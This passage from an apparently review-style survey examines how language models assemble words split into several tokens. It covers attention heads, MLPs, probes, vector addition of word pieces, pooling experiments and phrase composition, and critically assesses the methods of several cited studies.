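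Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (canonicity 0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). In these pairs, attention brings nearly the same vector to the last position in both runs, and patching that vector closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal from the first piece and that the MLP combines it with the last piece.

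The matching figures of 53% are slightly less direct evidence for the MLP's role than they seem. The tokens "lder" and "od" are different, so the patched MLP output would differ even if it reflected only the last piece. An MLP output from another word with the same ending, such as "ho" + "lder", would be a better control. The pairs that share their last piece do give some support. Patching a single MLP in those pairs closed up to 28% of the gap, so the MLPs' outputs depend on the earlier piece too.

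Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and three of them accounted for most of attention's effect in Layer 1. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three together closed 39%. The vectors they wrote had an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, so the signal from attention was still far from a finished word. The patch worked mostly through the content that the heads copied, and changing where they attended made almost no difference.

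### Where the heads attend

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the other half of the process, how a head comes to attend to the right piece. They analysed the weights of the first attention layer in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) without running the model on any text.

GPT-2 adds a token embedding e to a position embedding p before the first layer. A head's score for attending from position i to position j depends on a matrix W and a vector b, which training has fixed. Leaving out the rescaling, the score expands into six terms:

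score(i, j) = e_i W e_jᵀ + p_i W p_jᵀ + p_i W e_jᵀ + e_i W p_jᵀ + b e_jᵀ + b p_jᵀ

The first term depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For the token "iens" in head 7, " sap" had the highest value of all 50,257 tokens and "Al" the second highest. These pieces complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

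Kamoda and colleagues then tested how well the first term separates pairs that occur together in text from other pairs. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of the first kind scores above a randomly chosen pair of the second. Chance level is 0.5. Head 7 had an average AUC of 0.88, while several other heads were below 0.5. One of these, head 1, mostly links each token to itself, which doesn't help combine word pieces into a word.

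The two terms that involve only positions and fixed weights (p_i W p_jᵀ and b p_jᵀ) favour nearby tokens. Together with the first term, they direct attention to tokens that are close to the current one and likely to belong with it.

Measurements on running models are consistent with this account. In Llama2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues found that the second piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and that this attention then falls by up to 90%. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that attention is also more local in the early layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. They proposed detokenization as the first of four stages of processing, partly because deleting the first layer ruined a model's predictions while deleting a middle layer usually did little harm. The deletion result is weaker evidence,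 because removing the first layer also gives the later layers a kind of input that they never received in training.

The weights explain attention only in part. A head that always attended to the previous token would merge words that should stay separate, and Kamoda and colleagues could not explain how the model stops this for words that are already whole. Their method also covers only the first layer. In two larger GPT-2 models, Busigin and Pinter replaced the entire hidden state at the last piece after Layer 1 and closed only 2.3% of the gap, so most of the assembly in those models must happen later.

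### Longer words and other models

When a word has more than two pieces, the middle positions also contribute. Busigin and Pinter compared words such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only in the first piece. They replaced the hidden states at the middle positions of a successful run with those from a failed run. Because the tokens at those positions are the same in both words, any drop in canonicity must come from changing the information that the middle positions had collected from the first piece. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and by up to 21% in five-piece words.

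The middle positions therefore act as relays, each passing information on within a window of two or three layers. The window starts about one layer later for each position further along the word. Disrupting all the relays together did 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the separate disruptions added up, so they can partly compensate for one another. This also keeps long words from needing many more layers. In Llama2-7B, patching the whole hidden state closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words.

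In the extreme case, text is split into single letters. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between letters of the same original token in the first five layers, they recovered fewer of the original tokens from the hidden states in all three models. When they removed the directions that correspond to the recovered tokens, accuracy fell sharply if the removal began in the early layers but hardly at all if it began in the late ones. They conclude that the models need the recovered words early on. These results may exaggerate the importance of the early layers, because a removal that begins later also covers fewer layers.

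Busigin and Pinter repeated their main experiments on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In all of them, attention passed on a signal and MLPs near the same depth combined it with the last piece. Models may still build words differently in other respects. Peng and colleagues sorted six models into three groups by how the vector of a composed word relates to the vectors of its pieces.

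The depth of this process varied a great deal between models, in line with how each one represents word order. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, add a trained vector for each position. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama2-7B uses, rotates vectors inside attention so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to that distance. The table gives the first layer at which patching the hidden state at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap.

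| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE) | 6 | Layers 1–3 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | Layers 5–10 | Layers 8–14 | Layers 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to distances can pick out the previous token at once, while a model with absolute positions first has to compute which token that is. They have not tested this explanation. The closest comparison among their models is between GPT-J-6B (rotary, Layer 1 for two pieces) and GPT-Neo-1.3B (learned, Layer 5), which share a tokeniser and a training corpus, but GPT-J also has more than four times as many parameters. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train models that differ only in their position encoding.

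### Fetched from a store or computed afresh?

In both accounts, attention acts first and the MLPs second, but the accounts differ on what the MLPs do. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as holding a store of words, in which the collected pieces serve as the key to the right entry. Busigin and Pinter reject retrieval and instead describe a continuous transformation, in which the MLP computes the word's representation from the signal and the last piece.

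Kaplan and colleagues looked for words in the outputs of the MLPs. In the experiment with typos, these outputs matched the original word in at least one layer for 70% of the words, a few layers before the hidden states did. They then took words split into pieces, such as "eat" + "ing", and deleted only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had almost no effect.

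This experiment is partly circular, because the same read-out method was used both to choose what to delete and to measure the damage. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. The model answered 88% correctly with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name. The model evidently uses those outputs, but the result does not show whether the MLPs retrieved the word or computed it, since deleting it would do the same harm in both cases.

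The main evidence for the continuous account comes from an experiment in which Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Average canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal setting of α = 1, and then declined. They argue that this smooth curve rules out retrieval of a discrete entry, which would have produced a step or a threshold.

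The researchers scaled the MLP's output, and the gradual effect of doing so does not rule out lookup, because scaling a vector fetched whole from a table would also have a gradual effect. As an invented example, let the hidden state before the MLP be (1, 0), let the fetched entry be (0, 1), and let the intact word point along (1, 1). If the entry is scaled by α, the sum is (1, α). Its cosine with (1, 1) is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1 and 0.95 again at α = 2, so pure lookup can produce a smooth rise and fall. A better test would change the MLP's input in small steps, from the signal for "po" to the signal for "err", and check whether its output changes gradually or jumps.

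The accounts also seem to disagree about which layers matter. Kaplan and colleagues found that MLPs begin to supply whole words around layers 3 and 4, but Busigin and Pinter found that deleting the output of any single MLP after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. Their methods may explain much of this difference, since Busigin and Pinter deleted the same layer for every word, whereas Kaplan and colleagues chose the layers separately for each word. Another possible reason is that the hidden state can contain enough information to determine the word several layers before it resembles the word's embedding.

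The retrieval and transformation accounts are closer than their names imply. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer. A continuous transformation also needs stored knowledge. Nothing about "po" and "or" suggests a lack of money, so the model has to learn the link between spelling and meaning in training and store it in its weights. The meaning of such a word is therefore not, strictly speaking, composed from its pieces, even if the model arrives at it gradually.

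The same caution applies to Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much newer and larger model, in *Defragmenting Language Models*. They used Kaplan and colleagues' read-out to look for parts of words as well as whole ones. The tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could read "Lay" at "ay" after the first layer and the full name at "la" after the fifth. They found similar step-by-step merging in languages from English to Gujarati and concluded that the model's inner lexicon is compositional. The merging is good evidence against a store that contains only complete words, but "Lay" supplies only part of the spelling of "Layla" and doesn't contribute to its meaning.

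### Words that the tokeniser always splits

Rare words, technical terms and names often have no token of their own. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude them because measuring canonicity requires an intact word for comparison. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied such words in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* by looking for signs that their pieces disappear. Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which indicates the word's meaning.

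The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at one position to predict the token there and the tokens just before it. At the last piece of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. For example, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", both "Star" and "Wars" became hard to recover. There was no comparable drop at the first and middle pieces of names. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b.

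Feucht and colleagues call this drop in linear probe accuracy "erasure" and take it as evidence that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. This is reasonable, but the pieces may still be there in a form that a linear probe misses, and the drop does not show what replaced them.

They also tried to use erasure to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. They scored each sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, adding the drops for tokens inside the sequence and subtracting the drops for tokens outside it. From 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, and about 900 for Llama-3-8b, of which only 5% were. The Llama-2-7b list included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure is clear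 in averages, but it is a poor way to tell whether a model has assembled a particular word.

A later study by the same group provides better evidence that models use assembled words. Models repeat earlier text partly through attention heads that find the next token to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that attend to the end of a word and appear to copy the word as a unit. For example, when a model is about to repeat "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", such a head's output raises the probability of "ax", even though "w" has to come first.

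When the researchers disabled the word-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When they disabled the token-copying heads instead, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense, and it began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear. Disabling the word-copying heads thus hurt the tasks that depend on meaning, and these heads take their information from a word's last piece, where both accounts of detokenization place the assembled word.

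### Predicting a failed assembly

If assembly happens early, the early hidden states should already show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple probe. They ranked split words by canonicity, took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and averaged the hidden states of each group at the last piece. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

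d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

The score of a new split word is h·d, where h is the word's hidden state after Layer 2 of Llama2-7B and d is the fitted direction. The AUC was 0.94 for words presented alone. A probe fitted to split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97 on such words, and a direction fitted only to isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. With shuffled labels, the probe performed at chance. Across the twelve models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

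These figures come from an easier task than a practical detector would face, because Busigin and Pinter discarded the middle 60% of the splits, which are the hardest to classify. They kept all the splits of a word together, so no word appeared in both the training and test data, but the same last piece could. A probe might therefore learn that a final "d" or "n" often goes with failure. The last piece does not decide the outcome alone, since in the paired words "po" + "or" succeeds and "err" + "or" fails. Even so, a baseline trained only on the text of the pieces would show how much the hidden state adds.

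The probe was also trained on labels that exist only for words with their own token. An evaluator could calculate a score for a chemical name or a rare surname, where failed assembly may matter most, but could not use canonicity to check whether the score is right. Busigin and Pinter say that testing such words would require a different reference or a sign of success in the model's behaviour.

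## Whether the parts can be added or pooled into one vector

If a model can build "limit" from "li" and "mit", simple arithmetic on their vectors might do the same. Two studies tried this kind of arithmetic, and their results seem to disagree. Peng and colleagues added the vectors of two word pieces and found that, in most of their models, the sums were arranged much like the vectors of the whole words. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, merged the vectors within each word or phrase while a model was running, and the model often got wrong an answer it had previously got right. The first result suggests that a word's vector is close to the sum of its parts' vectors, while the second suggests that models need the parts to stay separate.

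### Adding word pieces

Peng and colleagues tested their 3,432 words in six instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some words can be split in two in several ways, such as "n" + "umeric", "num" + "eric" and "numer" + "ic", so they ran the experiment three times with randomly chosen splits. They fed each piece to the model by itself and combined the two vectors number by number. After a Procrustes alignment, they counted how often the nearest whole-word vector belonged to the right word.

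Addition did better than multiplication and absolute difference in every model and at every layer. The other two operations are weak baselines because they discard sign information. For example, 2 × 3 equals (−2) × (−3), and |3 − 1| equals |1 − 3|. No rotation applied afterwards can recover that information. Addition preserves each piece's contribution through the alignment, since W(a + b) = Wa + Wb for any matrix W. Using one piece's vector alone would have been a harder baseline to beat, since the vector for "umeric" may be close enough to the vector for "numeric" without adding the one for "n".

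How well addition worked varied a great deal, and the six models fell into three pairs.

| Models | Sum of pieces fed separately | Sum of pieces fed together | Information about word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-expanse-8B, Gemma2-9B | Close match at all depths | Slightly closer | Fairly stable |
| Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Good match early, weaker in later layers | Better in later layers | Fades in the middle, returns near the end |
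| Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B | Moderate match at the embeddings, then almost none | Close match in the middle layers | Fades fastest |

The base versions of the models showed the same three patterns with slightly lower scores, so the differences must arise in pretraining. Peng and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, but the developers have not disclosed enough about it to check. Each group contains only two models, and the two in the third group are both versions of Llama, so the grouping describes these six models and may not hold for language models in general.

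Peng and colleagues call the three patterns "composition strategies", but that name overstates what happens when the pieces enter separately. The model then cannot combine "li" and "mit", because it processes each as a text of its own and perhaps treats "mit" as the German word for "with". The low scores for Llama's later layers may therefore show only that those layers change an isolated fragment quickly. They don't establish either of the researchers' two explanations, that Llama composes words in some non-linear way or that it has memorised them.

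Feeding both pieces in together improved the match in all six models, especially Llama. This fits the evidence that models assemble a split word in their early layers, but it is weak evidence that addition itself works. If the hidden state at "mit" already represents "limit", a sum that includes it should resemble "limit" whatever the other vector contributes. Testing whether the sum matters would require comparing it with the last piece alone.

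### Why "li" plus "mit" can equal "limit"

A more basic problem with reading the result as composition is that "li" and "mit", like "po" and "or", have no English meanings that add up to the meaning of the whole word. If adding the vectors for "li" and "mit" still leads to "limit", the sum must contain something else that identifies the word, and spelling is the obvious candidate.

Adding the vectors for a word's parts can produce the word's vector even if the vectors contain no meaning. In a hypothetical language model, each vector has 26 numbers, each counting one letter of the alphabet. The vector for "li" has a 1 each for L and I, and the vector for "mit" has a 1 each for M, I and T. Their sum has a 2 for I and a 1 each for L, M and T, which is the vector for "limit". Addition would retrieve every word in this model except where two words are anagrams.

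Real vectors contain much more than letter counts, but they do contain spelling. Peng and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict a word's length from its vector. It did far better than the 3.5% accuracy of random guessing, both on whole-word vectors and on sums of the pieces' vectors. Addition preserves length. If weights w give w·r(li) = 2 and w·r(mit) = 3, then w·(r(li) + r(mit)) = 5, which is the length of "limit". A good score on the sums therefore shows that the pieces' vectors contain their lengths, since adding the vectors adds the lengths.

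The study's best evidence that meaning also matters comes from comparing its 2,316 root words with its 1,116 words that have meaningful parts. In every model, addition worked better for the words with meaningful parts, as expected if the meanings of the parts contribute.

But the random splits weaken this comparison, because a word with meaningful parts does not always split into those parts, as "n" + "umeric" shows. Such words may also be easier to retrieve because they tend to be longer and one of the two pieces may be nearly the whole word, as "prepare" would be in "prepare" + "d". Comparing different splits of the same word would be cleaner. If meaning matters, "numer" + "ic" should come closer to "numeric" than "num" + "eric" does, even though the letters are the same. The researchers had the data for this test, since they collected all the possible splits.

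Their probe for telling roots from words with meaningful parts reached a weighted F1 score of over 80% on the summed vectors, close to its score on the whole-word vectors. Random guessing would score about 56%. The F1 score for a class combines the share of words put in that class that belong there with the share of the class's words that the probe finds. Weighted F1 averages the classes' scores, weighted by class size.

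Peng and colleagues conclude that the sums preserve content, but spelling could explain much of this result. In "final" + "ize", the piece "ize" is enough to identify the answer, and a classifier that saw only the letters would probably learn to look for "ize", "ed" and "ing". Without such a text-only baseline, the probe shows that a sum still contains its parts, but not that it represents what "finalize" means.

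### Adding a tense or a plural

Arithmetic is a better test of composition when both parts mean something. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, looked for a single vector that turns any verb into its past tense. They collected pairs of single-token words such as "walk" and "walked", subtracted the embedding of the base form from that of the inflected form, and averaged the differences:

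o(past) = average of [e(walked) − e(walk), e(jumped) − e(jump), …]

The prediction is that e(walk) + o(past) will work as "walked". To test it, the researchers replaced the word's embedding with the sum and used Patchscopes to get the model to write out the word. They checked both the sum itself and the hidden states it led to in the first ten layers. These are the results for English in a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters:

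| Change to the base word | Single-token words: from the sum | Single-token words: within ten layers | Split words: from the sum | Split words: within ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |
| Comparative adjective | 40% | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| Capital letter | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| All derivations | 31% | 45% | 0% | 3% |

The columns for split words are the stricter test, because the averages were computed from single-token words and the model had never received a word like "walkable" as one vector. 56% of the split plurals came out right at some early layer, which is good evidence that the model can combine a noun with a plural. Capitalized words did better still, but capitalization changes a word's spelling and usually leaves its meaning the same.

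Derivations, which make a new word with a prefix or suffix, affect meaning the most, like the "un" in "unhappiness", and they almost always failed. The failure is hard to interpret because so few derived words have their own token. The offset for "un" was tested on only three single-token words, and it worked for 2% of about 3,300 split words. The offset for "ic" worked for both available single-token words but for at most 21% of 400 others. Either Llama has no consistent direction for these changes or a handful of words is too few to find it. A failed read-out may also mean only that the model couldn't spell the word, which matters more for long and rare words.

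Reif and colleagues then tested whether a model can work with such sums throughout a text. In Llama-3-8B, they removed about 10,000 inflected or capitalised tokens and represented those words by sums in both the input and the output. They left out derivations and words that had failed the earlier test, then trained the offset vectors on about five million tokens while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The average score on nine benchmarks fell only from 62.9 to 62.1. The score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell much further, from 66.5 to 58.2, so the sums were not perfect substitutes. In the 2026 version of the paper, they extended the method to models trained with it from the start and freed 10% to 40% of the vocabulary.

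This is a stronger result than a good geometric fit, because the model's own layers had to process the sums. But the read-out worked best in models with few whole English words in their vocabularies, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, and worst in models with many, such as Gemma2-9B. Reif and colleagues suggest that a model with room in its vocabulary for "walked" as a single token learns it as a separate item.

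Gemma2-9B is near the bottom of this ranking, although it was one of the two best models when Peng and colleagues added word pieces. The two methods differ in several ways, including that Peng and colleagues allowed a rotation and Reif and colleagues did not. Still, if a good fit for added pieces meant that a model builds words from meaningful parts, Gemma should do better with plurals and tenses. The contrast makes more sense if the fit depends largely on spelling.

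*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) is more sceptical of embeddings. In six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters, it finds that the embeddings of typographic variants of a word cluster together and that the embedding table contributes little to morphology, the structure of words. *Vocab Diet* measures something different, and the same table can have both typographic clusters and a consistent past-tense direction. The nearest neighbour of "walk" may well be "Walk", with "walked" further away, but the past-tense offset still works if "walked" lies in the same direction from "walk" as "jumped" does from "jump".

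### Separating meaning from spelling

A word's vector represents both what the word means and how it looks, so adding raw vectors adds both. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to separate the two in Llama-2-7b. They used two kinds of attention heads that Feucht's group had identified earlier, those that copy whole words and those that copy tokens. Each head multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix before writing to another position, and this matrix determines which information the head passes on. The researchers summed the matrices of the 80 strongest word-copying heads to get a "concept lens", and those of the 80 strongest token-copying heads to get a "token lens".

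They then tried classic word arithmetic, in which Athens − Greece + China should land nearest to Beijing. Sums of this kind found the right word 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% of the time after the concept lens was applied. The token lens worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses could make nouns plural, but only the token lens could change verb forms, such as "search" to "searches". The researchers think this is because those verb forms differ mainly in grammar, while "cow" and "cows" also differ in meaning.

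The 80% comes from a forgiving test. Each sum was compared only with words from the same task, so the candidates for a sum about capitals were capitals and countries, not the whole vocabulary. The results also depended on the layer, and some tasks worked poorly with either lens. When a sum was wrong, the nearest word was often one of the words used in it.

Even so, the lenses could help settle whether Peng and colleagues measured meaning or spelling. Their rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't filter out spelling. If someone applied the concept lens and then added "sun" and "rise", the sum might still lead to "sunrise", but "li" and "mit" should no longer lead to "limit". If both sums worked equally well, that would seriously weaken the case for spelling.

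### Pooling inside a running model

Aljaafari and colleagues call their method constituent-aware pooling, where a constituent is a word or phrase that forms a unit in a sentence. They ran a model up to a chosen layer, replaced the vectors of each multi-token unit with one vector, and ran the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. The units were either words that the tokeniser had split or phrases marked by a parser.

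They compared four ways of pooling. For a word whose two tokens have the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2):

- the maximum takes the larger number in each place and gives (3, 4)
- the average gives (2, 3)
- the sum gives (4, 6)
- the last-token rule keeps (3, 2) and discards the rest

The eight models had 124 million to 8 billion parameters and came from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Aljaafari and colleagues gave them three tasks built from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. In the first, the models had to name the word that fit a definition, such as "dog" for a domesticated carnivorous mammal. In the second, they had to give a synonym, such as "joyful" for "happy", and in the third, a broader category, such as "animal" for "cat".

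Every answer was a single token, and the researchers kept only the items that a model had answered correctly before pooling. A drop of 25% therefore means the model lost a quarter of its correct answers. The retained items were a minority, as Llama3-8B had named the right word for 25.2% of the definitions and GPT-2 small had found the expected synonym for only 2.6% of the words, or about 200 words.

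For Llama3-8B, word-level pooling on the definitions had the following cost in correct answers.

| Depth in the model | Maximum | Average | Sum | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.49% | 24.99% | 24.94% | 99.97% |
| 25% | 20.02% | 5.87% | 5.74% | 94.57% |
| 75% | 7.31% | 3.40% | 3.54% | 60.40% |
| 100% | 2.80% | 1.77% | 1.77% | 8.41% |

Averages and sums did almost equally well, as expected, because they point in the same direction and each layer rescales a vector before using it. Both did much less damage at 25% depth than at 1%. That agrees with the evidence that models assemble split words early, since blending the pieces matters less once the word has been assembled at its last position.

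Results on the other two tasks look far worse. On synonyms, Llama3-8B lost 83.50% of its correct answers after averaging at 25% depth and 50.55% at 75%. This is partly because the prompts are so short. Word-level pooling removed 21% of the tokens in Llama3-8B's synonym prompts, compared with 10% in the definitions. The scoring was also strict. Asked for a synonym of "journal", Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted "diary" before pooling and "di" afterwards, which counted as an error even though "di" could have been the start of "diary". Changing from one good synonym to another also counted as an error.

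Phrase-level pooling did the most damage. On the definitions, averaging over phrases eliminated 89.91% of GPT-2 large's correct answers at 1% depth and 42.06% at 75%. Aljaafari and colleagues left out the figures for Llama and Gemma because those models' outputs had become unusable.

Some of this damage has nothing to do with how the model represents phrases. In Qwen2.5-3B, averaging caused a 62.21% drop even at the last layer, compared with 2.38% for the last-token rule. Hardly any processing remains at that point, and the model predicts the next word from the vector at the final position. If the parser puts the final token into a phrase, averaging mixes that vector with its neighbours and spoils the prediction, while the last-token rule leaves it unchanged.

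### Does the damage show where meaning is composed?

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose meaning across their whole depth rather than in any particular layer. They reason that if a model had formed a stable representation of a word by some layer, pooling the word's pieces there should do little harm. Since pooling does harm at many depths, they infer that no such layer exists.

This inference is unreliable because pooling can do harm long after composition has finished. Suppose a model finishes assembling every word in the word's last piece by layer 3, and the final position of the prompt collects those words at layer 20. Averaging at layer 10 would blend each finished word with whatever remains at its earlier pieces, so the final position would collect a blurred version. Pooling would keep doing damage up to layer 20, even though nothing was composed after layer 3. The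 experiment therefore measures how long the later layers still depend on the separate vectors.

Pooling also shortens the text. When three tokens become one, everything after them moves two places closer to everything before them. Models with rotary encoding recalculate distances in every layer, so the later layers use the wrong distances. GPT-2 adds its position vectors once, at the start, so unmerged tokens keep their original positions, while a merged token gets a mixture. Aljaafari and colleagues expected the change to damage the rotary models less than GPT-2 but did not find this. They acknowledge that shifted positions may have contributed to the damage.

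The researchers tried to rule out an effect of shifted positions with a control that copied the pooled vector back into every position of the word, which keeps the text at its original length. Accuracy fell sharply. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 large at 75% depth, it was 6.2%, compared with 96.7% with ordinary pooling. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on fine details at each token, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Pooling removed only about 3% of the tokens in GPT-2's definitions. In a prompt of 15 tokens, merging one two-token word removes 6.7%, so fewer than half of such prompts can have contained anything to merge. The control should have left the other prompts unchanged. Something else in it must have disrupted the model, so the result doesn't show how much the shifted positions matter.

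In a second, more informative control, the researchers merged random groups of tokens instead of words, and accuracy was between 8 and 55 percentage points lower than with word-level pooling. They present this as proof that the damage from pooling reflects linguistic structure, but it is at least as good a reason to emphasize how much better the pieces of one word tolerate merging than unrelated tokens do. One would expect this if the model already treats the word as something like a unit.

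### The last token, model size and fine-tuning

Llama3-8B had the most dramatic loss in the study, 99.97%, when it kept only the last token of each word. Aljaafari and colleagues write that such drops exceed 90% across models, and they question the common practice of using the last token as a summary. But on the definitions, only the Llama and Gemma models lost that much. At 1% depth, the two GPT-2 models lost about 23% and the three Qwen models between 15% and 19%. At 75% depth, GPT-2 large lost 6.31% and Qwen2.5-3B lost 5.30%. These smaller losses fit well with the model having assembled the word at its last token.

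Llama's loss of 60.40% at 75% depth does not fit, but it may be an artefact of tokenisation. The tokenisers of Llama 3 and Gemma normally put a special marker at the start of every text, while those of GPT-2 and Qwen do not. If the pooling procedure merged this marker with the first word, the last-token rule would have deleted it. Many attention heads attend to the first position by default, so deleting the marker could ruin a model's output whatever the words mean.

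This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why word-level pooling removed about 10% of the tokens in Llama's definitions and 9% in Gemma's, compared with only 3% in GPT-2's and Qwen's. That difference is odd because Llama 3 has a much larger vocabulary than GPT-2 and should split fewer words. Repeating the experiment with the marker kept separate would settle the matter. Until then, the 99.97% figure is poor evidence against reading a word from its last token.

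The claim that larger models are more fragile also has mixed support. It holds for Qwen on the definitions, where the loss from averaging at 25% depth rose from 4.21% to 4.45% and then 8.59% as the models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But the Llama 3B model lost 8.08% and the larger 8B model only 5.87%. On synonyms at 75% depth, GPT-2 small lost 94.23% and GPT-2 large 27.59%. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly, so the questions differed between models. A larger model may lose more simply because its set includes harder questions.

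Aljaafari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the three tasks for three rounds, without any pooling, and then repeated the test. Gemma-2B's loss from averaging at 75% depth fell from 31.03% to 14.99%, and Llama3-8B's loss from the last-token rule fell from 60.40% to 30.50%. The researchers attribute the remaining fragility to the architecture and not to training, but that seems premature if brief training on ordinary examples can halve the damage.

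They also offer a theoretical explanation, which is that training to predict the next token encourages a model to delay combining its tokens. Part of the argument is that a later layer can't contain more information about an early layer than the layers in between do:

I(R₁; R₃) ≤ I(R₁; R₂)

Here R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the hidden states at three successive depths, and I measures how much information two of them share. The inequality is correct, but it holds for any chain of processing steps. It would hold both for a model that combined all its tokens in the second layer and for one that combined them only at the end.

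### How both results can hold

A difference in method explains most of the conflict between the two experiments. Peng and colleagues tested whether sums and whole words have the same arrangement after the best possible rotation. Aljaafari and colleagues passed the pooled vector to the next layer unchanged. A set of sums can match the whole words perfectly after a rotation and still be useless to a model, because the model would not normally apply that rotation.

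The experiments also used different standards of success. Peng and colleagues only required a sum to be closer to its own word than to the other words, a test that a blurred vector can easily pass. Such a vector can still fail in the pooling experiments, where the merged vector had to do everything that the separate vectors had been doing, including supplying information to attention from several positions.

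Where the experiments overlap, they agree fairly well. Peng and colleagues found a close match in Llama's middle layers when the model received both pieces together. Llama3-8B lost few of its definitions when the pieces of a word were averaged at 25% depth or later. These results suggest that, after the early layers, a sum or an average preserves most of what the model needs for this task.

*Vocab Diet* comes closest to joining the two approaches, since it uses simple addition and then makes the model use the result. It succeeds with many plurals and tenses, less often with new words, and hardly ever with derivations. None of these studies includes the corresponding experiment for word pieces, which would rotate the sum of "li" and "mit" with the fitted map, put it in place of "limit" and check whether the model continues the sentence as before. If the substitution worked for "sunrise" but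 not for "limit", that would be much better evidence of composed meaning than a high retrieval score.

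## Phrases, idioms and noun compounds

The words in a phrase have meanings of their own, unlike most pieces of a split word, such as "li" and "mit" in "limit". For example, "brown" and "cow" both contribute to the meaning of "brown cow". Researchers can therefore test whether a phrase's vector can be predicted from the vectors of its words, and whether the prediction is worse for idioms like "kick the bucket", whose meaning doesn't come from their words.

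Most early studies used encoders such as BERT, in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Later studies have mostly used decoders such as Llama and GPT-2, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### The same words in the opposite order

In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) tested five encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, on 3,345 pairs of phrases whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, were rated 0.724. They measured how well the cosine between the two phrases' vectors correlated with these ratings across the pairs. The correlations were strong, especially when they represented each phrase by the average of its token vectors.

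But similar phrases often share words, so a vector that only recorded which words were present would also score well. Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on 410 pairs that contain the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812 but "law school" and "school law" at only 0.382. On these pairs, the correlations were often close to zero. They improved when the phrases appeared in sentences, but none reached 0.3.

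Averaging the word vectors is a poor choice for this second test, because swapping two words hardly changes the average before the first layer. Larger differences can arise only in the layers, as each word's vector comes to reflect its neighbour. The low correlations in later layers are therefore more informative, because by then the vectors could have encoded the difference between a law school and school law.

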